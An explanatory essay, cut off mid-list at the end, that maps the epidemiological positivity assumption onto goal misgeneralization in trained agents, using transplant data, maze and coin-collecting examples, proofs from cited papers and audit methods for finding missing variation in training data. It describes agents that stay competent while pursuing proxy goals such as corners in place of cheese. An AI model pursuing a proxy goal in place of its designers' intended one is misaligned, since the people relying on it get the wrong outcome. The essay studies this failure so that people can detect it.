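# Missing variation in training data and what it leaves unknown about an AI agent's goal

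## Overlap in data and wrong goals in trained agents

Comparing two courses of action requires data with overlap, which epidemiologists usually call positivity. This means that people of every relevant kind had some chance of following each course. If a hospital's doctors give a new heart to every patient in critical condition, its records will include no critical patient who went without a transplant. Nobody can learn from those records how such a patient would have fared, even if the same doctors add a million more.

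Training an artificial agent can leave the same kind of gap. The designers may reward the agent correctly every time but never put it in a situation where the intended goal and some other goal call for different behaviour. The agent may then learn the other goal, a failure that machine learning researchers call goal misgeneralization. Epidemiologists and statisticians have exact terms for how a gap in the data affects an inference. These terms apply to agents with little change, but they are easier to learn from examples involving patients.

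### What a hospital's records can show

Statisticians describe the effect of a treatment through potential outcomes. For a transplant, $A=1$ if the patient receives it and $A=0$ if not, and $Y=1$ if the patient dies. Each patient has two potential outcomes, $Y^{1}$ with the transplant and $Y^{0}$ without it. The effect on that patient is the difference between them, but only one ever occurs. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025), in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, give the example of low birth weight and inflammation in adulthood. A researcher can measure inflammation in an adult who was born small, but not in the same person born at a normal weight. Researchers therefore settle for averages, such as the death rate if everyone had a transplant minus the death rate if nobody did.

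Those averages still include outcomes that nobody saw. To get at them, researchers usually rely on three assumptions. Consistency means that the outcome on record for a patient who received treatment $a$ is that patient's potential outcome $Y^{a}$. This sounds too obvious to state, but it fails when one label covers several different treatments. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, mention differing doses of a drug, and differing reasons for losing a job. Exchangeability means that among patients who are alike on the recorded characteristics $L$, the treated and the untreated would have fared equally well on average under the same treatment. If doctors prefer to give hearts to nonsmokers and nobody wrote down who smoked, exchangeability fails. The third assumption is positivity:

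$$P(A=a \mid L=l) > 0 \quad \text{for every } l \text{ with } P(L=l) > 0$$

In words, every kind of patient who occurs in the population has a non-zero chance of receiving each treatment under comparison.

In their textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) work through an example with twenty patients, each representing a billion identical patients so that chance does not affect the results.

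| Condition | Deaths with a transplant | Deaths without a transplant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Not critical | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Taken all together, 7 of the 13 transplant patients died and 3 of the 7 others, so transplants look harmful. But the doctors gave most of the hearts to the sickest patients, and within each condition the death rates are equal. The remedy is to take the rate within each condition and weight it by how common the condition is. Without transplants the death rate for the whole population comes to

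$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{8}{20} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{12}{20} = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5,$$

and the same sum for transplants also gives 0.5. The transplants made no difference.

If the doctors had instead operated on all twelve critical patients, the records would include no untreated critical patients. The two-thirds in the sum came from the three who went without transplants, so that death rate would now be unknown. If we call it $q$, the population's death rate without transplants is $0.1 + 0.6q$. Since $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, we can tell from the records only that the population's rate is between 0.1 and 0.7.

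A researcher who overlooks the gap may still get a precise number. Inverse probability weighting, another common method, weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment that patient received, so that someone with an unusual treatment stands in for similar patients who did not get it. It gives the same answer as the sum above when positivity holds, but Hernán and Robins show that when positivity fails, one common form of the calculation compares two different groups of people. If eight of the twelve critical patients die after their transplants, the same two-thirds as before, the weighted death rate is 0.5 with transplants and 0.1 without them, because only patients who were not in critical condition contribute to the second rate. Transplants then appear to cause forty extra deaths per hundred patients, although they have no effect in this example.

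Positivity has a practical advantage over exchangeability because researchers can partly check it, starting with a count of who received which treatment. It is required only for the variables that matter for the comparison, and only in the population the researcher wants to describe. For example, if eye colour has no bearing on survival or on who gets a heart, researchers don't need to check whether blue-eyed patients had a chance of both treatments.

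### Gaps that more data can fill and gaps that it cannot

The hospital has an identification problem. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. It is partially identified if they would narrow it to a range, such as the 0.1 to 0.7 above. Estimation is the separate problem of getting close to an identified quantity with finite data.

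*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) uses this distinction to sort violations of the condition. Its example is a sample in which one subgroup has fifteen people, all of whom received the treatment. This could happen in two kinds of population. In the first, people of this kind cannot go untreated. In the second, each has a 1 in 100 chance of going untreated, and the sample happened to include no such person. The paper calls the second case "unlucky", but at those odds a group of fifteen would contain nobody untreated about 86 times in 100. The two samples look the same, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data arose. The difference affects what to do next, because a sample with 1,500 such people would include about fifteen untreated ones in the second population but none in the first.

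A combination missing from the data is a structural violation if the way the data arise makes it impossible, and a random violation if it is possible but happens to be absent from the sample. According to *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026), no statistical procedure can repair a structural violation, but extrapolation may get around a random one.

A near violation is a combination that does occur, but so rarely that little can be learned from it. (Some authors apply "near" to random violations.) *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether weekly attendance at religious services makes people give more to charity, and who accounts for how often each person attended before. Few people switch to weekly attendance in any given year, so even a large survey may include only a handful of the relevant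 cases. This makes estimates unstable. In a simulation in *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* (2025), an estimator that depended on dividing by a probability close to zero had up to 100 times the variance of an estimator for a related effect that relied on a different positivity condition.

The borders between these kinds are not sharp. Doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy, but they make mistakes, so the probability that such a patient receives it is above zero. Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation, and leave researchers to judge from their knowledge of the subject whether the mistakes are common enough to be useful.

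Researchers often fill an empty cell by fitting a statistical model, which estimates the cell's value from the pattern in the others. For their subgroup of fifteen, Zivich and colleagues fit a standard regression that assumes the two characteristics defining the subgroup do not interact. This fills the cell, but the estimate is only as good as that assumption. They also try a random forest, a more flexible machine learning method that sorts people into small groups and averages within each one. It does not escape the problem, because whether it gives the empty cell a value depends on the minimum group size, which the analyst picks. With a minimum of ten people, its estimates are close to those of the regression. With a minimum of five, it can estimate the chance of going untreated in the subgroup as zero, and the calculation then fails because it divides by zero.

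### Two rules that fit the same records

The trouble can arise even without biased treatment decisions like those at the hospital, where sick patients were more likely to get hearts. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (Dawid and Constantinou, 2014) gives a small example. A patient's score before the treatment decision, $L_1$, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The score afterwards is $L_2 = L_1 + A$, so treatment adds exactly one point. This rule holds everywhere, and no variables are hidden. In the available data, however, doctors never treat anyone, and the question is what would happen if they treated everyone.

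Consider a second rule, $W_o$, which equals $L_1$ for an untreated patient and 0 for a treated one.

| Score before | Treated? | Share of the data | True rule | Rule $W_o$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No | One half | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | No | One half | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Yes | None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | None | 2 | 0 |

Both rules match every record, and would do so even in an infinite data set. But they make opposite predictions about treating the patients in question. Suppose the score counts symptoms, so lower is better. The average without treatment is 0.5. Treating everyone raises it to 1.5 under the true rule but lowers it to 0 under $W_o$, which would make the treatment a perfect cure. Dawid and Constantinou also give the reverse case, a rule that fits perfectly where doctors treat everyone but is wrong for untreated patients.

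Even if $W_o$ seems contrived, choosing a simpler rule does not guarantee a correct one. Any rule that returns $L_1$ for untreated patients fits the data. The simplest of these is $L_2 = L_1$, which is simpler than the true rule but wrongly implies that treatment has no effect. These data cannot show whether a preference for simple rules has selected the correct one.

The paper's general definition of positivity is the one that carries over best to agents. Let $P_o$ be the probabilities under which the data arose, and $P_s$ the probabilities under the strategy that someone wants to evaluate. Positivity holds if, for every event $E$,

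$$P_s(E) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P_o(E) > 0.$$

Every situation that can arise under the new strategy must also have had a non-zero chance of appearing in the data. Statisticians call the set of all situations with such a chance the data's support.

Read literally, positivity is very demanding. Dawid and Constantinou point out that when doses vary continuously, the chance of seeing any one exact dose in the data is zero, so positivity fails for a plan that prescribes it. The usual solution is to assume that outcomes change smoothly with the dose, so that data from patients on nearly the same dose can be used instead. Systems that learn from images or text rely on a similar assumption, since they rarely receive the same input twice. The assumption works well for small gaps in the data, but it helps much less when a whole combination is missing and the data contain no similar cases.

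### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The designers supply a reward, which is a number for each step. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) write the reward as a function of the state, the action and the next state in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the agent tries different actions, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make behaviour with high reward more likely. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets during training, with their probabilities.

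Training selects parameters that produced well-rewarded behaviour in the situations that came up. It doesn't follow that an agent with this training wants the reward, or wants whatever the designers were rewarding. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem in a way that closely fits the counterexample. Two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both score well on the training data but behave differently on other data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on inductive bias, the learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

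Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the end of the level was a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that freezes or wanders at random has also failed to generalize, but it has lost its competence. To separate the two failures, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the path $\tau$ that an agent takes through its surroundings is better explained by the agent optimizing some reward function or by it following a fixed routine with no aim. They average the probability of the path over many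 candidate reward functions to get $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and over many candidate routines to get $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and yet, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Both averages depend on how much weight each candidate gets beforehand, so the classification involves some judgement.

Shah and colleagues' definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. It adds the requirement that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task well. They use "goal" to mean a task that the system's behaviour can be seen as carrying out, whether or not anything inside the system represents it.

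None of this involves a mistake in the reward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which the designers' reward or training data encourages something they did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the specification is correct but leaves the goal underspecified, because it is compatible with more than one. Checking every reward in the training set for errors would therefore find nothing, just as an audit of the hospital's death certificates would reveal nothing about untreated critical patients.

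This case closely matches that of the patients, with the reward in place of the outcome and a missing combination of features in place of the missing treatment. In a simulated game with a correct reward function, consistency and exchangeability hold more or less by construction, because the program gives the correct reward for each situation and no unrecorded decision, like a doctor's choice of treatment, determines which features appear together. Positivity can still fail, as it did in the counterexample. If the simulator cannot produce the combination, the violation is structural and longer training will not fix it. Yet the designers of a simulated environment have much the same control as experimenters, who take positivity for granted because they assign the treatments themselves. The designers could often have varied the feature that stayed fixed.

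A missing combination makes goal misgeneralization possible but not certain. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions: training varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient, since an agent might learn the intended goal anyway. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore examines the wider question of whether someone who knows how an agent was trained can predict what it will do in environments it has never seen.

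The same gap also limits what an observer can learn about the agent's goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for two goals that produce indistinguishable behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. An agent with the intended goal and an agent with the proxy would leave identical training records. The data can therefore fail to settle both which goal the agent should learn and which goal it did learn. Testing the agent in a new situation after training can help show which goal it learned, but by then it is too late to help the agent learn the intended one.

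An epidemiologist who finds an empty cell in the data can leave it empty or restrict the study to groups of patients in which both treatments occurred. An agent's policy has no such option built in. Its network computes an action for every input, including combinations of features that never occurred in training, for which the training data contain no information about what the designers would want.

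## Stating which goals and which situations are being compared

Suppose a simulated mouse trains in a series of mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which always lies in the top-left corner. After training, the mouse runs straight to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies mazes of this kind. Before anyone can say whether the mouse's goal is the cheese or the corner, they have to specify which goals they are comparing, in which situations the difference between them matters, and who is trying to find out.

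### Rival goals, situations and inferences

The mouse might be heading for something other than the cheese or the corner, such as the end of the longest wall, and no list of such alternatives would be complete. But many of them make no practical difference. For example, raising the reward for the cheese from 1 to 2 changes the reward function but not the best route.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether the difference between two reward functions matters. Let $R^*$ be the true reward function, $f(R)$ the data that a reward function $R$ would generate, and $g(R)$ whatever we want to compute from it, such as the best policy in a given environment. The data are sufficient if, for every reward function $R'$,

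$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*).$$

Any reward function that fits the data then leads to the same result as the true one, even if infinitely many fit.

Whether the training data pass the test depends on which situations $g$ includes. If the mouse will only work in mazes with the cheese in the corner, its training data are sufficient and nobody needs to know which goal it has, but the data are insufficient if the cheese may be anywhere. Epidemiologists are used to this dependence on the target. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) removed the women from a randomized trial of two text messages, one offering home test kits for sexually transmitted infections and the other a walk-in test. They then asked what effect the messages would have at another, simulated clinic. The men's data could support an estimate for the men there, but not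 for the whole clinic, because 57% of its patients were women.

Finally, the inference might be made by a learner, which has to work out the intended goal from its training data, or by an observer, who has to work out the agent's goal from its behaviour. The two may need different evidence. If the cheese had been in many different places during training, the mouse would have had the evidence it needed, but an observer who saw the trained mouse only in mazes with the cheese in the corner could not tell which goal it had learned.

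The observer also has to separate goals from beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, so as to maximize good outcomes. The observer knows this goal. The system also knows exactly how each treatment affects blood pressure and outcomes in its usual patients. What would it choose for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed value by a second drug? Bellot and colleagues write down two models of how the treatments work, which agree about everything that happens in the usual patients. With blood pressure fixed, the models disagree:

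| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, and so cannot predict its choice.

Observers also need a positivity condition. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent takes every action with non-zero probability in the data, which rules out an agent that always does the same thing in the same circumstances. They suggest this may be reasonable if the agent explores for a while before settling on a course of action. An observer who starts watching after the exploration ends may see too little variation in the agent's actions, however many situations the designers provide.

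### Translating the terms of causal inference

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explicitly compare reward modelling to causal inference. Reward models learn from human preferences to score another model's outputs. People read a prompt and two responses, and choose the response they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the three texts as a treatment assigned to the reader and the choice as the outcome. They then restate the assumptions of consistency, exchangeability and positivity for this setting.

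Taken literally, their version of positivity would require every possible prompt to have a non-zero chance of appearing with every possible pair of responses. They replace it with a weaker condition, latent positivity. This assumes that texts affect the choice only through a limited number of features, such as topic and tone, and requires every combination of those features to have a non-zero chance of occurring. If two features always occur together, nobody can separate their effects.

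Moving from whole texts to features also makes the comparison work for the mouse:

| Causal inference | Training an agent | The mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment | The feature that may carry the reward | Whether the square it reaches has cheese |
| Stratum (patients who are alike on the recorded characteristics) | The rest of the situation | Whether the square is the corner, and where the walls are |
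| Outcome | Reward, or a person's preference | 1 or 0 |
| Doctors' treatment decisions | The designers' choice of situations, and the agent's own actions | Cheese always in the corner |
| Target population | Situations in deployment | Mazes with cheese anywhere |
| Positivity | Each value of the feature has a non-zero chance of occurring in every relevant setting of the rest | Cheese and no cheese, both in the corner and elsewhere |

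*Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* defines positivity for any two separate sets of variables, whether or not they include a treatment. Here, the two sets can be the presence of cheese and the kind of square. In training, every corner the mouse reaches has cheese and no other square it reaches does, so cheese outside a corner and a corner without cheese both have probability zero.

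Other researchers have borrowed parts of this framework. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses causal language for learned rewards that predict people's preferences accurately but produce bad behaviour when an agent optimizes them. Skalse and colleagues follow the economist Charles Manski in describing the ambiguity that data leave, rather than adding assumptions until only one answer remains, as others do. Bellot and colleagues build on bounds that Manski and others developed for causal effects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead compare their mazes to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to predict the right answer in training. None of these papers goes as far as describing the cheese as a treatment and the corner as part of a stratum, and that analogy has limits.

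### Where the comparison breaks down

Epidemiologists usually want to know the size of an effect. For an agent, an error about the reward matters only if it changes the best policy. Suppose the training data don't determine whether cheese outside the corner earns a reward of 0.3 or 3. An epidemiologist would call this quantity unidentified, but if nothing else in the maze earns a reward, the mouse should take the shortest path to the cheese either way. A much smaller error can be serious if it gives an empty corner a slightly higher reward than the cheese. To compare two goals, we therefore have to compare their optimal policies.

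An agent also helps produce its own data. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that this can destroy overlap even when the environment allows every combination. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. At first it wanders, so it may reach any location after seeing either signal. Once it has learned the shortest routes, it always goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one. It can then tell from its location which signal it saw, so it can ignore the signal without losing any reward.

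To test whether agents do this, Suau and colleagues put trained agents in a version of the maze with a patch of ice that made them slip from one route to the other. Performance dropped because the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. The researchers call the cause "policy confounding" and contrast it with the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, who built the misleading correlation into the training levels.

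*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives a simpler example. An agent must collect a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Under the best policy $\pi^*$, it always has the key by the time it reaches location 6, next to the door, so the expected reward for opening the door from there is 1. But if someone places the agent at location 6, written $\text{do}(L=6)$, the reward is 1 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that has learned to rely on location alone will try the door even without the key.

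The problem is worse for methods that learn only from the current policy's data, because the policy keeps narrowing that data. Suau shows that the advantage function, which is common in these methods, can help. It measures how much better an action turned out than the average across situations the agent treats as alike. In effect, this multiplies each case by one minus its probability among those situations, so rare cases count for relatively more. But like the weights epidemiologists use, it cannot supply a case that never occurs.

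The last difference is that a statistician can decline to answer, while a policy always produces an action. The mouse is like the clinic in the text-message study, which has to decide what to offer women whatever the researchers conclude. Zivich and colleagues write that "avoidance of a decision is still a decision". Designers can let the agent stop and ask for help, but it then needs some way to recognize when to do so.

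### Why ambiguous training can produce the wrong goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines goal-environment ambiguity in terms of optimal policies. Let $U$ be the objective used in training, $\tilde U$ a rival objective, and $\mathcal S$ the set of training distributions. Training is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if the two have the same set of optimal policies on every distribution in $\mathcal S$. The rival substantially diverges from $U$ if, on some distribution, possibly outside training, every policy optimal for $\tilde U$ scores very badly under $U$.

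The paper's Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may produce any agent whose policy is optimal for $U$ on every training distribution. If training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the lemma says, this method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof constructs one:

1. Take an agent that follows an optimal policy for $\tilde U$ on every distribution, both in training and outside it.
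2. On each training distribution, $U$ and $\tilde U$ have the same optimal policies. The agent's policy is therefore optimal for $U$ there as well.
3. Since the method may produce any agent that is optimal for $U$ in training, it may produce this one.
4. Because $\tilde U$ substantially diverges from $U$, there is a distribution on which the agent does very badly by $U$. By step 2, this distribution cannot be in the training set.
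5. On that distribution the agent still pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly. It has kept its competence but has the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization.

For the mouse, $U$ rewards reaching the cheese and $\tilde U$ rewards reaching the corner. An agent that always runs to the corner performs perfectly in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

The lemma proves that misgeneralization is possible, but gives no reason to think it likely. It depends on the assumption that training may produce any agent that is optimal in training. That assumption would be false if the learner's inductive bias reliably favoured either cheese or corners. With a bias towards cheese, the mouse would learn the intended goal from the same mazes, while a bias towards corners would make it learn the wrong goal every time. The paper's appendix defines a related notion, indifference between two agents, by what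 is possible "for all the developers know". Read in this way, the lemma limits what developers can promise on the basis of perfect training performance, but does not establish how often misgeneralization happens. The paper then uses the lemma to prove an impossibility theorem about training AI systems to answer honestly.

### Distinguishing situations

Ambiguity is a property of a whole training environment, and a single maze with the cheese in the right place can be enough to remove it. For an audit, it is more useful to classify situations one at a time, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do. They call each maze layout a level, $\theta$. Let $R$ be the intended goal, $\tilde R$ the proxy, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in that level under $R$, with later rewards discounted. A level is non-distinguishing if

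$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

In such a level, every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal, so training there never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy well.

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible result under the intended goal by more than $C$:

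$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \;\not\subseteq\; \Big\{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C\Big\}.$$

When $C=0$, every level is one or the other. With a larger $C$, some levels may be neither, because pursuing the proxy in them reduces performance on the intended goal, but by too little to meet the threshold $C$.

Whether a maze is distinguishing depends on its walls as well as on whether the cheese is out of the corner. In the paper's version, an episode ends when the mouse gets the cheese or runs out of time.

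| Cheese | Can the mouse reach it? | Distinguishing? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the corner | Yes | No | The shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other |
| In the corner | No | No | Every policy earns nothing under either goal |
| Elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Some policy that is optimal for the corner never gets the cheese |
| Elsewhere | No | No | Every policy earns nothing under the intended goal |

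If the cheese is $d$ steps away and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the best possible return is $\gamma^{d-1}$. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets nothing, so the level is $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ below $\gamma^{d-1}$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and cheese ten steps away, this bound is about 0.91. If the mouse cannot reach the corner, every policy is equally good for the proxy, including those that find the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call such levels "possibly" distinguishing, because some ways of pursuing the proxy get a lower return in them, but the way a given agent has learned may not.

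The learner's and the observer's questions have different answers in a maze where the cheese is walled off but the corner is open. The learner gets no information about the intended goal, because it receives no reward whatever it does. An observer may still learn something, since a mouse that wants to reach the corner will go there, while one that wants the cheese has no reason to. The maze would not count as ambiguous under the definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, because the two goals have different sets of optimal policies. But it does not protect against misgeneralization, because Step 2 of the proof requires only that policies optimal for the proxy also be optimal for the intended goal, and in this maze they are.

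Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same classification to describe the change from training to deployment. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a proportion $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger proportion $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. If $\alpha$ is zero, positivity fails, because deployment includes levels that could not have appeared in training. If $\alpha$ is tiny but above zero, there is a near violation of positivity.

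The paper proves that a near violation can be just as dangerous when training is imperfect. Suppose that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that training stops at some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may stop at such a policy. In deployment, some such policy loses more than $\beta C$. For example, if $\alpha = 0.005$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, it loses at most 0.005 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment. Like Lemma 1, this result shows only what is possible, although the paper's experiments also produced misgeneralizing mice when distinguishing levels were rare.

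The proportion $\alpha$ depends on which proxy the auditor considers. In another of the paper's environments, the mazes also contain a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. If the cheese moves around the maze but always sits on the dish, most levels distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the corner, but none distinguish it from seeking the dish. An auditor who considered only corners would find plenty of variation in these mazes and miss that the cheese was always on the dish.

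## Finding the variables that never vary

An audit for overlap starts with a list of the features the reward could depend on, because people only find a gap in a variable if they think to check it. The auditor then counts how often the values of each feature occur in the training data and judges why any gaps are there.

### From a list of features to a table of gaps

The list should include everything in the intended goal, such as the cheese, and anything else the agent can perceive that might predict the reward. In the mazes this could be the corner, the dish, the colour of the floor or the length of the path. If the training environment is a simulation, the auditor can read the program that generates the levels. A parameter with a fixed value produces a feature that never varies, and two parameters computed from the same random number produce features that vary only together. Text from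 the web has no such program, so the auditor has to label a sample of it.

The next step is to cross-tabulate the features. Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes, each in a new maze, and the auditor records where the cheese was:

| Position of the cheese | On the dish | Off the dish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the corner | 9,900 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 0 |

The right-hand column is empty, and the cell for cheese on a dish outside the corner is thin.

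Counting each feature separately is not enough to find missing variation. In the example from Zivich and colleagues, all fifteen people with both defining characteristics received the treatment. Separate counts don't reveal this, because 90 people in the sample with the first characteristic were treated and 25 were not, and for the second the numbers were 53 and 26.

A table of every combination of features soon has more cells than the data can fill. *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) describes a hypothetical study of a social benefit programme that records seven ordinary characteristics, such as income, age and type of home, each divided into two to five groups. Counting people with and without the benefit separately gives 8,640 combinations. Most auditors will have to tabulate only two or three features at a time.

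Designers also need to count independent cases. An agent that takes 100 steps in each of 10,000 mazes produces a million reward records, but the designers placed the cheese only 10,000 times. If they reused the same 200 mazes, they placed it only 200 times, however long training lasted.

For each empty cell, the auditor asks whether the combination could occur in deployment. No maze will have cheese inside a solid wall, so that gap does no harm. The auditor then sorts the remaining gaps into structural and random violations, a distinction the epidemiologists Westreich and Cole drew in 2010. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs to know how the data arose. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) discusses ambulances equipped to diagnose and treat strokes at the scene. These ambulances serve only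 a limited area, so the records are unlikely to include anyone they treated outside it. We know this gap is structural because of the rule for sending out the ambulances, not because of the number of patients.

In a simulation, the auditor can look up the rule in the code, or generate a million mazes without training an agent in them. If neither is possible, the count gives only an upper limit on the probability of a missing combination. If a combination never appears in 10,000 independent episodes, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.03%, but we can't tell whether it is zero.

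### A constant, a tie and an untried action

The simplest gap is a variable that has the same value throughout the training data. If every floor in the training mazes is grey, the data cannot show whether the reward would be the same on a blue floor. This gap is easy to detect once floor colour is recorded, but people rarely think to record something that never changes.

Tied features are harder to notice because each of them varies. If the cheese and the dish appear in hundreds of places across a set of mazes, but always together, separate counts of their positions would show plenty of variation. The auditor would find the tie only by comparing the two. One way to search for ties is to create a variable for each pair of features that records whether they agree. A tied pair then produces a variable with one value throughout, like the grey floor.

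Comparing features two at a time does not find every dependence between them. Suppose half the mazes have a dish and, independently, half have a window. The floor is blue if the maze has exactly one of the two and grey otherwise. For any two of these three features, each of the four combinations occurs in a quarter of the mazes. But four of the eight combinations of all three never occur. For example, no maze has a dish, a window and a blue floor.

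The third pattern is an action that the agent never tries. The designers might put cheese at the end of a side passage in one maze out of ten, but a mouse that has learned to ignore side passages will never find it. A table of the mazes would show no gap, so the auditor needs a second table, built from the agent's own log, with a row for each situation and a column for each action. The auditor also needs to update this second table during training, because the policy confounding that Suau and colleagues found can remove variation that was there at the start.

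Random exploration may not help much. Suppose the mouse moves at random one time in ten, choosing among four directions, and otherwise heads back out of any side passage. The chance that it goes five steps down a passage without turning back is $0.025^5$, or about one in a hundred million. Positivity technically holds, but the mouse will almost never see the cheese.

### Tools for more variables than a table can hold

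The best-known tool for samples with many characteristics is the propensity score, which Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced in 1983. It is the probability that a person with characteristics $l$ receives the treatment:

$$e(l) = P(A=1 \mid L=l).$$

Researchers usually have to estimate each person's probability of treatment with a model that predicts treatment from the person's characteristics. They then look for people with estimates close to 0, who had little chance of being treated, or close to 1, who had little chance of going untreated.

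For the mazes, an auditor could train a classifier to predict whether a square has cheese from everything else about the square. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) includes a theorem that limits the classifier's accuracy under strict overlap, which requires every propensity score to lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. No classifier can then be right more than a fraction $1-\eta$ of the time, so if one is right 99% of the time, $\eta$ can be at most 0.01. Low accuracy shows much less about overlap, since the classifier may be weak, or it may predict one small subgroup perfectly and the rest poorly.

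According to *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, propensity scores can also vary substantially with the choice of model, and extreme scores identify individuals but not the subgroup that causes the problem. The paper uses an algorithm that searches for subgroups directly. It splits the sample by one characteristic, then by two together, and so on up to a limit the analyst chooses. It flags any subgroup that is large enough to matter and in which the treatment is too rare. Among 1,175 students who had experienced violence in childhood, the algorithm found thirteen subgroups in which the treatment, high religious involvement, was too rare. One consisted of 57 students with particular levels of parental education, only 2% of whom were highly involved.

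"Too rare" here means below $5/(\sqrt{n}\,\ln n)$ in a sample of $n$. For 10,000 mazes the threshold is 0.54%, so the algorithm would not flag the example above, in which the cheese is outside the corner 1% of the time. The threshold was meant for estimating average effects, and it does not depend on how often the combination will occur in deployment.

Many researchers look instead for very large inverse probability weights, which indicate thin cells. But a person who isn't in the data has no weight. Hofstede gives an extreme case in which the treated and the untreated have no characteristics in common. Everyone's treatment is then perfectly predictable, so every weight is 1 and nothing looks wrong. He also simulated samples of 500 people, gradually reducing the overlap between the two groups. A measure he calculated from the weights and outcomes at first worsened as information was lost.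 With one common estimator, however, it later improved, and reached its best possible value when no overlap remained.

To find out how much harm a gap does to an estimate, researchers can run a simulation. Wang, Petersen and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnosing Bias in the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Estimator*, describe the procedure, and Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, explore it further:

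1. From the real data, fit a model of who receives the treatment and a model of the outcome.
2. Pretend that both models are true, and calculate the treatment effect they imply.
3. Use the models to generate many artificial data sets of the same size as the real one.
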